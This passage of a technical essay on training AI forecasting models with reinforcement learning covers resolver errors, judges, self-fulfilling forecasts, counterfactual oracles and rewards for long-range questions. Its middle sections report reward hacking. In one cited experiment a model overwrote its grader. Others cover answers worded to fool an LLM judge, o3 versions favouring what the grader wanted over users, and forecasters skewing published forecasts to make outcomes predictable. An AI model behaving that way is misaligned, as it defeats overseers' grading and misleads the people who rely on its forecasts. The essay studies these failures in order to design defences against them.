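| Only the price before the event | Yes | Misleading signals, if prices are inputs or targets | Compare several prices, or leave them out |

The Bitcoin markets show how a correct verdict can still teach something undesirable. Suppose that late trading goes against a strong favorite in 5% of windows. With the study's rates, the favorite loses

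> 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 34% = 2.65%

of the time instead of 1%. A model trained on these windows learns to give strong favorites a 97.35% chance of winning. This is accurate for as long as the pushes continue. When Polymarket changed its settlement rule in August, such a model would suddenly have been underconfident, even though Bitcoin itself behaved as before.

The number of these questions makes the problem worse. A market that resolves every five minutes produces 288 resolved questions a day, so a trainer who samples at random from a platform's resolved questions could end up with thousands of them. Limiting the number of questions from any one series would prevent this.

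Trainers can also write their own price questions from historical data, such as whether the average price over an hour was higher than the day before. Since no bet pays out on exactly that question, nobody had a reason to manipulate the answer. If trainers import existing markets instead, they should resolve them with the source each market names, because the Binance price gave a different result from the official one about 15% of the time.

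### A verdict the model cannot influence

The trained model could also gain from influencing the resolver, because its reward depends on the verdict. A sealed resolver, which never receives the forecast, prevents this. *Future-as-Label* generated all its questions and outcomes before training began, so its resolver couldn't have received any forecasts from the model.

Sealing also keeps GRPO's comparison of rollouts fair, because the model can't cause a resolution mistake that benefits one rollout over another. The model can still learn which events the resolver tends to miss.

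It is harder to keep a model from influencing its own resolutions in a live system. In FutureWorld, which waits a day for each outcome, the model and the resolver both use the web. If the model could also post comments or edit pages, it might change what the resolver reads. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, the model exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. A forecaster that searches the live web should therefore be able to read pages but not change them.

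### Judges that read the answer

A formula can easily score probabilities, but free-text answers often need a judge, which is often a language model. If the question is who will lead the next government, the judge has to decide whether "the finance minister" matches the name of the person who took office. Because the judge has to read the answer, it can't be fully isolated from the model being trained.

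Suppose eight rollouts all give wrong answers, but the judge accepts one because of its wording. If rewards are 1 or 0 and only the mean is subtracted, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. A random mistake by the judge would probably favor a different kind of answer next time. But if the same kind of wording always gets answers accepted, training keeps reinforcing it, and the model uses it more and more.

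This is why Gupta and Joshi consider such errors the most dangerous kind, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In controlled arithmetic experiments, one such error reduced the share of problems solved from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another stopped the model's progress at 64.3%. The model never learned to exploit a third, which rewarded it only half the time. The damage depended on how much the output that triggered the error raised the reward, and how often the model produced that output by chance before training.

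The same thing happened when an ordinary language model was the judge. In one study in the review, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed because the model had found answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

Testing the judge before training gives limited protection, because the answers change as the model learns. One judge in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes, because the models made similar mistakes.

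Trainers can often score forecasts without a judge. If the trainer lists the candidates in advance, the model can give each one a probability, and a formula can score those probabilities. For names that can't be listed in advance, a simple program can compare a short answer with the correct name and its known variants. In mathematics, such programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones. The trainer would have to compile the variants carefully, but the model couldn't use persuasive reasoning to change the program's result. If a judge is unavoidable, the trainer should show it only the final answer, so that the model's reasoning can't sway the verdict.

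Extra rewards can also reintroduce a judge into a sealed system. In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues deducted reward for missing explanations. This is reasonable, but it makes the reward depend on more than the probability. A model could pass such a check with text that only looks like an explanation. A small deduction for obvious failures, like theirs, seems safer than a large reward for explanations that a judge finds convincing.

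### Training a model to please its grader

A model may also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

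This was one training run, and it didn't involve forecasting. A forecaster with the same habit would try to predict the recorded verdict instead of the event. With a sealed resolver, this would make little difference to its behavior, because the reward already favors reporting the probability of a recorded Yes. The habit matters more if the model can later influence the resolver, or if users want a forecast of something for which nobody will record a verdict.

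Trainers could use pairs of prompts to test whether a model is forecasting the event or the resolver's record of it. Both prompts would contain the same question, criteria and news, but one would add that the resolver often misses events reported only in the local language. A model that forecasts the event should give the same probability for both. If the added information lowers its probability for an event that only local-language news would report, the model is forecasting the record.

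### When the forecast changes the event

A published forecast can alter the event even if the resolver is sealed and nobody cheats. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster publishes the probability that a struggling bank will fail by Friday. The higher the published probability, the more customers withdraw their money. Let f(q) be the chance that the bank fails if the forecaster publishes q. A forecast q is self-fulfilling if f(q) = q, because publishing it makes it accurate.

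More than one forecast of the same event can be accurate once published. Suppose publishing a 40% chance that a bank will fail makes its customers nervous enough that the chance is in fact 40%, while publishing 95% sets off a run that raises the chance to 95%.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Average Brier score | Average log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | −0.67 |
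| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | −0.20 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 95% scores much better because it makes the outcome more predictable. The score doesn't measure the harm. If publishing 5% had given the bank a 95% chance of staying safe, that forecast would have scored exactly as well as the one that caused the run.

The average Brier score of any published forecast q is

> (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

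where the squared term is the forecast's error and the rest is the uncertainty of the event. If the forecast has no influence, f(q) is a constant, and the forecaster can improve its score only by being accurate. If it has influence, it can also improve its score by making the event more certain, and this can be worth some loss of accuracy.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. In toy simulations, this difference was often substantial.

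If a bank's customers react less strongly, the chance of failure given a forecast q might be f(q) = 0.25 + 0.4q. Each extra percentage point in the forecast then raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Squared error | Uncertainty of the event | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41.7% | 41.7% | 0 | 0.2431 | 0.2431 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |

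The accurate forecast is 41.7%, but 25% has the best score of all. The forecaster understates the danger by ten points, because this reassures customers and makes the outcome easier to predict. If b is the slope of f, here 0.4, the size of the understatement at the best-scoring forecast is

> f − q = b(1 − 2f) / (2(1 − b))

With a slope of 0.05 and the same 35% chance of failure, it would be only 0.8 points. The problem is therefore serious mainly for forecasters with a large audience or for events that depend on confidence, such as bank runs.

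Training on past events doesn't create this incentive, because the outcome came before the forecast. Live training with GRPO would weaken it. Suppose the system publishes m, the average of many rollouts, and scores them all against the same outcome. Each rollout has little influence on m, so the best-rewarded answer is close to f(m), the chance of failure once m is published. No rollout gains an advantage by making the outcome more certain, since that would improve the rewards of similar rollouts too. The incentive returns when developers compare forecasters by their public records. If one forecaster had published 40% for many such banks and another 95%, the developers would probably keep the second, whose forecasts caused the runs.

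### Scores that keep such forecasts accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that for Yes or No questions, a different proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one, if there is a limit to how strongly the forecast affects the event. An exponential rule illustrates how this can work. Choose a number K and pay the forecaster

> If Yes: e^(Kq) × (1 + K(1 − q))
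> If No: e^(Kq) × (1 − Kq)

If f(q) is the chance of Yes, the average reward is e^(Kq) × (1 + K(f(q) − q)). Setting its slope to zero gives

> q − f(q) = b / K

so a larger K makes the best-rewarded forecast more accurate. With K = 20 and the second bank, the forecaster does best by publishing 45%, and the bank then has a 43% chance of failing. The error has fallen from ten points to two.

This accuracy makes training much harder. At K = 20, the factor e^(Kq) is about 7 for a forecast of 10% and about 66 million for a forecast of 90%, so updates from a few confident forecasts would overwhelm everything else the model learned. A smaller K gives more manageable rewards but allows larger errors.

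The rule also doesn't prevent the run on the first bank. For a self-fulfilling forecast, the average reward is e^(Kq), which is higher at 95% than at 40%. Replacing K with −K would give the lower forecast the higher average reward, but the trainer would first have to decide for each question which outcome is worse. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can give the same guarantee for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of three banks will fail first.

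### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed removing the influence instead, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward that depends on its answer only when nobody reads the answer. For a forecaster, the procedure would be:

1. The model writes its forecast, and the system stores it.
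2. A random draw, which the model can't predict, decides whether anyone may read it. There is a small chance that nobody may.
3. If the forecast stays hidden, the system waits for the outcome and scores it as usual. If people read it, the model gets a fixed reward, whatever it answered and whatever happens.

Causing a bank run no longer helps the model, because a forecast can cause one only if people read it, and the model gets a fixed reward whenever people read its forecast. Its best answer is the probability that the bank fails if nobody sees the forecast.

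That is also the design's main limitation. Suppose the first bank has a 20% chance of failing if no forecast is published, but publishing 20% alarms some customers and raises the chance to 30%. The model correctly answers 20%, but anyone who reads that answer gets a number ten percentage points too low. For some purposes, the probability without a published forecast is more useful. For example, a government deciding whether to support the bank may want to know what would happen if nobody intervened.

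Hiding forecasts also requires many questions. The earlier comparison of 70% and 60% answers needs 336 outcomes. Collecting that many from hidden forecasts takes 33,600 questions if the system hides 1% of its forecasts, and 3,360 if it hides 10%. The people running the system must not read the forecasts drawn for hiding, even in a crisis, when they most want to. Otherwise, the model can again earn rewards by influencing the people who read its forecasts.

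The forecast must also not reach the public by another route. If a second copy of the model publishes its answer to the same question, customers learn roughly what the hidden forecast was, and the outcome used for the reward then depends on the model's answer.

Training on past events meets Armstrong and O'Rorke's condition on every question, without hiding anything from users, because nobody could have read the forecast before the event. Every outcome can therefore safely provide a reward. A model trained this way learns to forecast a world that hasn't seen its forecasts, and its answers may become less accurate once many people act on them. If the developer later retrains it on questions it answered in public, the outcomes will include the effects of those answers. A record of which forecasts people saw, and when, would let the developer leave out the questions whose outcomes the forecasts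 could have affected.

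## Why events far in the future give so little reward

Training on past events keeps a model's forecasts from affecting the outcomes, but it limits how far ahead the model can practice. The forecast date must come after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the question must resolve before the training run. If the cutoff is the end of May 2025 and the training run starts at the beginning of December 2026, the longest possible horizon is 18 months. One-week questions can begin at almost any time in that window, one-year questions can begin only in its first six months, and two-year questions don't fit.

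Most training horizons are much shorter. Ye and colleagues report median horizons of between six and ten days in Forecast-Dojo. When they rebuilt OpenForecaster-8B's question set, they used only articles dated more than 30 days before the resolution, so the horizons in that set are at least a month.

Waiting a few years for outcomes doesn't help much, because developers replace their models with ones that have later cutoffs. If a question asked in 2026 resolves in 2031, a trainer can use it only with a model whose training data ends before the question was asked, and by then that model will be about five years old. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes the cutoff as greatly limiting the usable training data. Almost none is left for questions that take several years to resolve.

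### Waiting for outcomes in a live system

FutureWorld, the live system from the opening section, avoids the cutoff problem by asking each evening about the next day's events. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into Yes or No questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day. Filtering leaves about 2,000 questions, and the system keeps 500 of them, balancing the subjects and dropping similar questions. The model answers each one four times, and its reward the following evening is the negative Brier score.

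Even with a one-day horizon, many answers arrive late. Over five days, Han and colleagues found no usable outcome for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time, because the source hadn't published yet or the event had been postponed or canceled. The system checks for an outcome only once, then discards these questions. At that rate, 500 questions a day yield about 320 outcomes, or about 2,600 over the eight days of training. Checking again on later evenings would probably recover some of the rest.

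Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the original models and every daily version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day, and the gains covered most subjects. On a separate set of harder questions, the trained models beat the original models and sometimes also GPT-5.4 with web search.

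These results show that a model can learn from delayed rewards, but not exactly what it learned. An answer without a valid probability earned −1, the worst possible reward, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting. The models could also find prediction-market odds in their searches and may have learned to copy them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of those odds.

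The same system with a one-year horizon would accumulate 182,500 unresolved questions before it received its first reward. If it kept updating the model daily on other questions, each rollout would come from a version 365 updates old when its reward arrived. GRPO can correct for small differences between the model that generated a rollout and the model being updated, but its correction becomes unreliable for large ones. The developer may also have retired the model by then. Han and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a strong baseline in spring 2026, and by October Ye and colleagues were comparing their model with GPT-5.6 Terra.

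### A thousand questions that count as ten

Long-range questions often depend on the same few events. A global recession would affect unemployment, elections and government debt in dozens of countries. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes give as precise an average as

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10.

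| Questions | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so writing more questions about the same period soon stops helping. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a trainer would have to estimate it for each question set.

In the earlier example, it took 336 independent outcomes to tell a 70% forecaster from a 60% one. If each period supplies only ten independent outcomes, the trainer needs 34 separate periods. That is 34 weeks for one-week questions but 170 years for five-year questions, even if each period is independent of the others.

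The formula applies to errors that push all the forecasts in the same direction. Learning which events are more likely than others is easier. Suppose half the events have a 40% chance and half have a 60% chance, and one model gives these probabilities while another answers 50% to every question. A shock that makes all the events more likely helps the better model on one half and hurts it equally on the other, so with the same correlation of 0.1, about 350 questions from a single period are enough to tell the two models apart. A trainer could therefore teach a model which countries are most at risk of a debt crisis long before teaching it how common such crises will be.

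### Sources that don't last

A source must also survive until the question resolves. If a statistical series has a constant yearly chance of being discontinued or redefined, the share that survives unchanged is:

| Yearly chance | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

As an illustration, if each source has a 3% chance of becoming unavailable each year, a question that needs two independent sources has only a 30% chance of still having both after 20 years. This makes it harder to keep the usual protection against a single bad source.

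*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of forecasts that were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers found two sources, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. A 1980 forecast put the number of cities with more than a million inhabitants in 2000 at 400, but the sources had figures only for other years.

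Annulling such questions avoids resolving them wrongly, but it may bias the remaining set. A government in crisis may stop publishing the statistics that would confirm the crisis, so annulment would remove more Yes than No outcomes.

Question writers can name a successor series in advance, or appoint people to judge the outcome. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a version of Muehlhauser's review with full footnotes, describes a Metaculus question about a disputed nuclear technology. Two named people would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and three physicists would vote if they disagreed. Using judges allows questions for which no statistic exists, but the forecaster then has to predict the judges' opinions as well. Over 20 years, the judges may also die or lose interest.

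### Events that almost never happen

Many of the most important long-range questions are about rare events. If 1,000 independent questions each have a 0.1% chance of Yes, on average one will resolve Yes, and there is a 37% chance that none will. By the formula used earlier, telling a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 16,000 questions. At the 0.1% rate, a resolver with a false Yes rate of 1.5% would also record about 15 false Yes verdicts for every event that happened.

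Some events have no Yes cases to learn from. There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through those 25 years would still have been

> 0.95²⁵ = 28%

Twenty-five years without the event are only 3.6 times as likely if the risk is near zero as if it is 5% a year. If the event doesn't happen in that time, a 25-year forecast near zero gets an almost perfect score whichever risk was the true one.

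### Human forecasts scored decades later

People's past forecasts might show whether long-range forecasting is possible at all. Muehlhauser looked for this evidence for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found that most old forecasts are nearly useless for measuring accuracy, many because they are too vague. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

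The precise forecasts had other problems. Few came with probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Most had no simple baseline, such as extending the current trend, so it's hard to tell a skilled forecast from an easy one. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but decided that it didn't support any major conclusions either.

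Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, avoided several of these problems. In 2022 they scored forecasts they had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

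The table shows the Brier scores. The baseline gives every event in a row the same probability, equal to the fraction of that row's events that happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
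| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with time partly because more of the events had happened, which makes any forecast harder, so the comparison with the baseline is more informative. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was still half the baseline's. On borders, the forecasters beat the baseline by about a third at 5 and 10 years but only by about a tenth at 25, and expertise made no difference.

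In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts, so the experts weren't simply predicting danger everywhere.

However, this success depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. Some countries were included in both years of the study, so those three produced five Yes outcomes among 42 questions. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, but they overlap heavily, so the test overstates the evidence for the experts' advantage.

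The nuclear war forecasts show how a single event can reverse such a record. In 1997, the experts gave an average chance of 5% for the next ten years and the non-experts gave 13%, so the experts scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts.

The study also provides little evidence about how well people forecast small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Their results are good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they can't show how quickly accuracy declines over longer periods in general.

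The best evidence at shorter horizons comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants picked the right side about as often as chance would, according to data in Open Philanthropy's footnotes. Superforecasters, the tournament's most accurate participants, did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Skilled forecasters can therefore beat chance a year ahead, at least on the kinds of questions the tournament used.

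### AI forecasts at different horizons

The evidence on AI covers even shorter periods. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets lasting 2 to 337 days, with a median of 89. It collected forecasts at five points in each market's life and compared the models' Brier scores with the market's. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a score 17% better than the market's just after the markets opened and 83% worse just before they closed.

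Market prices become more accurate as news arrives and more people trade, so models are compared with a much stronger forecast near resolution. Their better results against the market at longer horizons therefore don't show that they forecast better further ahead. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), absolute scores generally improved for both models and markets as resolution approached. Some models in that paper also beat the market at longer horizons, which fits the same explanation.

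*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tracked models' accuracy on daily news questions from January 2020 to December 2024. On average, accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones, with a steeper decline around the knowledge cutoff. The models could remember the earlier events but had to forecast the later ones, so the decline doesn't measure forecasting alone. It also reflects how stale a model's knowledge is, which is different from how far ahead it is forecasting. If a model with a 2023 cutoff can read today's newspaper, it forecasts tomorrow's news only one day ahead, even though its training knowledge is old.

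Comparisons between AI and human forecasters have a similar limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its continually updated test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that these lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because equal accuracy over weeks doesn't establish equal accuracy over years.

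### Models that have read only old text

A trainer could get longer horizons without waiting by using a model whose training text ends decades ago. If that text ends in 1930, a question about 1950 has a 20-year horizon, and its outcome is already known.

A modern model can't replace one trained only on earlier text, even if the trainer gives it only old documents. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models on past economic growth, giving them only a date. Most modern models remembered which years had been strong. For comparison, the study also tested models trained only on earlier text, which couldn't know the answers. Some of these still scored up to 0.64 on a ranking test where guessing gets 0.5, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. A trainer who checks a modern model for memory should therefore compare its score with that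 of a model trained only on earlier text, rather than with chance.

Several groups have built models with early training cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds Polish models to this group, lists ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built such models that can follow instructions. They describe these models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events are without leakage.

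For recent cutoffs, such models can be fairly capable. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated web text. They came within a few percentage points of ordinary models of similar size on standard tests. These models are still small, and each different cutoff requires training another model from scratch.

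Earlier cutoffs allow longer horizons but leave much less text to train on. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens and wrote a test based on 2,344 historical events to check the model's competence and whether it knew anything from after its cutoff.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. It did worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. Poor scans are one likely cause of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

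Levine and colleagues also measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This may reflect how predictability declines with horizon, but new words and changes in writing style would also raise surprise. Probabilities on resolved questions would be a better test, and Levine and colleagues plan to measure further how forecasting declines with horizon.

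Leakage is a problem here too. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because some of its training documents had wrong dates or contained later introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which may have introduced some modern ideas. If a trainer rewarded this model for forecasting the 1940s, the model could score highly by repeating leaked details.

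Even with a perfectly clean model, the amount of available history limits the number of independent outcomes. The years from 1931 to 2026 contain only nine separate decades. If each decade supplies the equivalent of ten independent outcomes, the total is 90, far fewer than the 336 in the earlier example. The yearly ChronoGPT models offer 18 starting years for ten-year questions, but those questions all fall within the same 27 years.

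Models trained only on old text therefore seem most useful for testing long-range forecasts and for teaching a model which events are more likely than others. One model could forecast from many starting dates if the trainer gave it dated newspapers from after its cutoff. The main obstacle to training would then be the model's limited general ability, since the outcome-trained forecasters that improved most started from models that already reasoned well.

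### Whether short-range skill carries over

Most trainers will have to teach a model on questions that resolve within weeks and hope that it also improves on questions that take years. Some habits should carry over, such as starting from how often similar events happen and avoiding extreme probabilities without strong evidence. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the 8-billion-parameter model, reports that training on news questions improved calibration on science, mathematics and factual questions, which differ from the training data much more than long-range forecasts do.

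The post also reports that long-term predictions became more consistent after training. For example, a consistent forecaster never gives an event a lower chance of happening within ten years than within five. Good long-range forecasts must be consistent in this way, but a model that gives every event a 1% chance over any horizon also passes this check.

Other habits learned from short-range questions may harm long-range forecasts. Over eight days, the best forecast is often that nothing will change, and a model can score well by finding the latest news report. Today's news matters less over ten years, and small risks accumulate. An event with a constant 5% chance each year has a 0.11% chance of happening within eight days, but a 72% chance within 25 years.

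A tiny error in a short-range forecast can therefore become a large error in a long-range one. If a model learns that the eight-day risk is 0.2% when it is really 0.11%, it takes about 23,000 independent eight-day questions to detect the mistake. Even if the model compounds that risk correctly over 25 years, it will forecast a 90% chance instead of 72%.

People have trouble with compounding as well. When Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years, most raised it less for the later periods than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct calculation and were also the most accurate. This suggests that practice in compounding might help a model, but with so few events, it's hard to separate the effect of compounding well from that of knowing more about nuclear weapons.

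The study's two subjects also suggest that transfer depends on the topic. Knowledge of which governments wanted a bomb, and what was stopping them, stayed useful for decades. No comparable knowledge seems to have helped the experts on borders. Short-range training is more likely to carry over if it teaches a model about lasting causes rather than how to find news quickly.

A trainer could test whether training on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts by using a model whose cutoff is 18 months old. One copy would train only on questions that resolve within a month. Both it and the original would then forecast one-year questions that begin no later than six months after the cutoff, so that the outcomes are already known. To prevent leakage, the training questions would have to resolve before the one-year forecasts begin. The test should focus on whether the trained copy ranks events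 by likelihood better than the original. The one-year questions cover much of the same year, so a single recession could make the copy's overall optimism or pessimism look right or wrong.

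## Rewards that do not wait for the outcome

Training on short-range questions gives a model no direct reward for a forecast about 2031. A trainer can reward that forecast much sooner by using a substitute for the outcome, such as a market price, a later forecast, the model's answers to related questions, other forecasters' answers or a grade for its reasoning. But the model then learns to match the substitute, including its errors.

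### Market prices

Levy trained small models on the prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume. A separate language model with web access summarized the news on each question, and the trained model read the summary and gave a probability q. With m as the market price, the reward was

> m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q)

This quantity, the negative cross-entropy, is the average log score that q would earn if the event had probability m, and it is highest at q = m. The price doesn't depend on how the event turns out, so outcome noise doesn't affect the reward.

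| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained on prices | −0.62 | |

All three trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, but Sonnet was a weak baseline. It scored only slightly better than −0.693, the score for answering 50% to every question, whatever the prices are. If the prices averaged 15%, a model could score about −0.42 by answering 15% every time. Comparing the trained models with the best constant answer would show how much they had learned about individual questions.

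The short summaries probably limited the larger models' performance, and some were also wrong. According to one, the June 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran had clearly been broken under the market's rules. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat and Sonnet improved much more.

These scores measure agreement with the market, not with what happened. They also don't establish that prices are a better reward than outcomes. Levy's outcome-trained models got stuck at 50%, but they had different questions and a different source of information, and dividing the rewards by their spread may have hurt them more.

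The choice between prices and outcomes is a trade of variance for bias. Suppose that N similar events each have a 70% chance. The average of their outcomes has a squared error of about 0.21/N, which shrinks towards zero. If the prices share an error b and each also has its own random error with standard deviation s, their average has a squared error of

> b² + s²/N

and the first term never shrinks. With s at eight percentage points, outcomes become the better guide after about 2,000 events if the shared error is one point, but after only about 80 if it is five. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports the same pattern from a simulation and recommends prices for events with few precedents and outcomes for events with many.

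The paper also warns that a model trained only on market prices can hardly be more accurate than those prices. It could still beat some individual prices, because training on many markets averages out their random errors, but it would learn any error the prices share.

One remedy is to reward the model for approaching a mixture of the price and the outcome. If the outcome has weight w, the best answer is

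> (1 − w) × price + w × true probability

If the true probability is 70%, the market price is 60% and the outcome has a weight of 0.2, the mixture averages 62%. It removes 96% of the outcome's variance but only 20% of the price's error, so a trainer with many resolved questions should give the outcome more weight. *Advancing Event Forecasting* also suggests giving less weight to prices from markets with few participants, or showing the model the price as evidence.

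Market prices are probably least reliable for distant events, where training most needs a substitute for the outcome. Suppose an event in four years has a 1% chance and Yes costs 5 cents. A trader who buys No at 95 cents expects to get back 99 cents, a gain of about 1% a year. Few people would tie up their money for that, so the price of Yes can stay at five times what it should be.

### Later forecasts

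A trainer can also score today's forecast against one made next month, when more is known. Temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains each estimate on the one that follows it in the same way. If next month's forecaster is well calibrated and has all of today's information, its forecast will on average equal the best forecast possible today.

Suppose a rocket is due to launch in March, after a test in February that it has a 50% chance of passing. The launch has a 90% chance of success if the rocket passes the test and 30% if it fails, so the correct forecast in December is 60%. Scoring the December forecast against the launch outcome gives a target of 100% or 0%, with a variance of 0.24. Scoring it against a good forecast made after the test gives a target of 90% or 30%, with a variance of 0.09, so detecting a ten-point error takes 144 such questions instead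 of 384.

This works only if the later forecasts are right. In the next example, launches always have a 60% chance of success, and no useful news arrives beforehand. A model forecasts each launch three months, two months and one month ahead, and before training its forecasts are 50%, 70% and 80%. Each round of training sets each of the first two forecasts to the value the next forecast had before that round. Training either leaves the one-month forecast at 80% or adjusts it using launch outcomes.

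| Round | Forecasts without outcomes | Forecasts with outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 70%, 80% |
| 1 | 70%, 80%, 80% | 70%, 80%, 60% |
| 2 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 60%, 60% |
| 3 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 60%, 60%, 60% |

Without outcomes, the forecasts agree perfectly after two rounds and are all 20 points too high. Further training changes nothing, because every forecast already gets the best possible reward. With outcomes, the correction moves back one step per round. The three-month forecast gets worse at first, because training moves it toward forecasts that are still uncorrected.

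The trainer needn't wait five years for such an anchor, because a five-year question becomes a one-month question in its last month, and plenty of those have already resolved. The weakness is that errors can add up along the chain. If each of 60 monthly steps adds half a percentage point of error in the same direction, the first forecast will be off by 30 points. Yearly steps mean fewer points where errors can enter, but the trainer has to wait a year for each reward.

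The trainer must also treat the later forecast as a fixed target. If training rewards both forecasts for agreeing, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its forecast.

*Advancing Event Forecasting* discusses using later market prices and the model's own later forecasts as training targets. In its simulation, later prices were sometimes better targets than the original prices or the outcomes, particularly when traders had misjudged how likely the intermediate event was. The paper also suggests treating later prices close to 0% or 100% as outcomes. That would bring back the bias from questions that close early, unless the trainer uses every question, whatever its later price.

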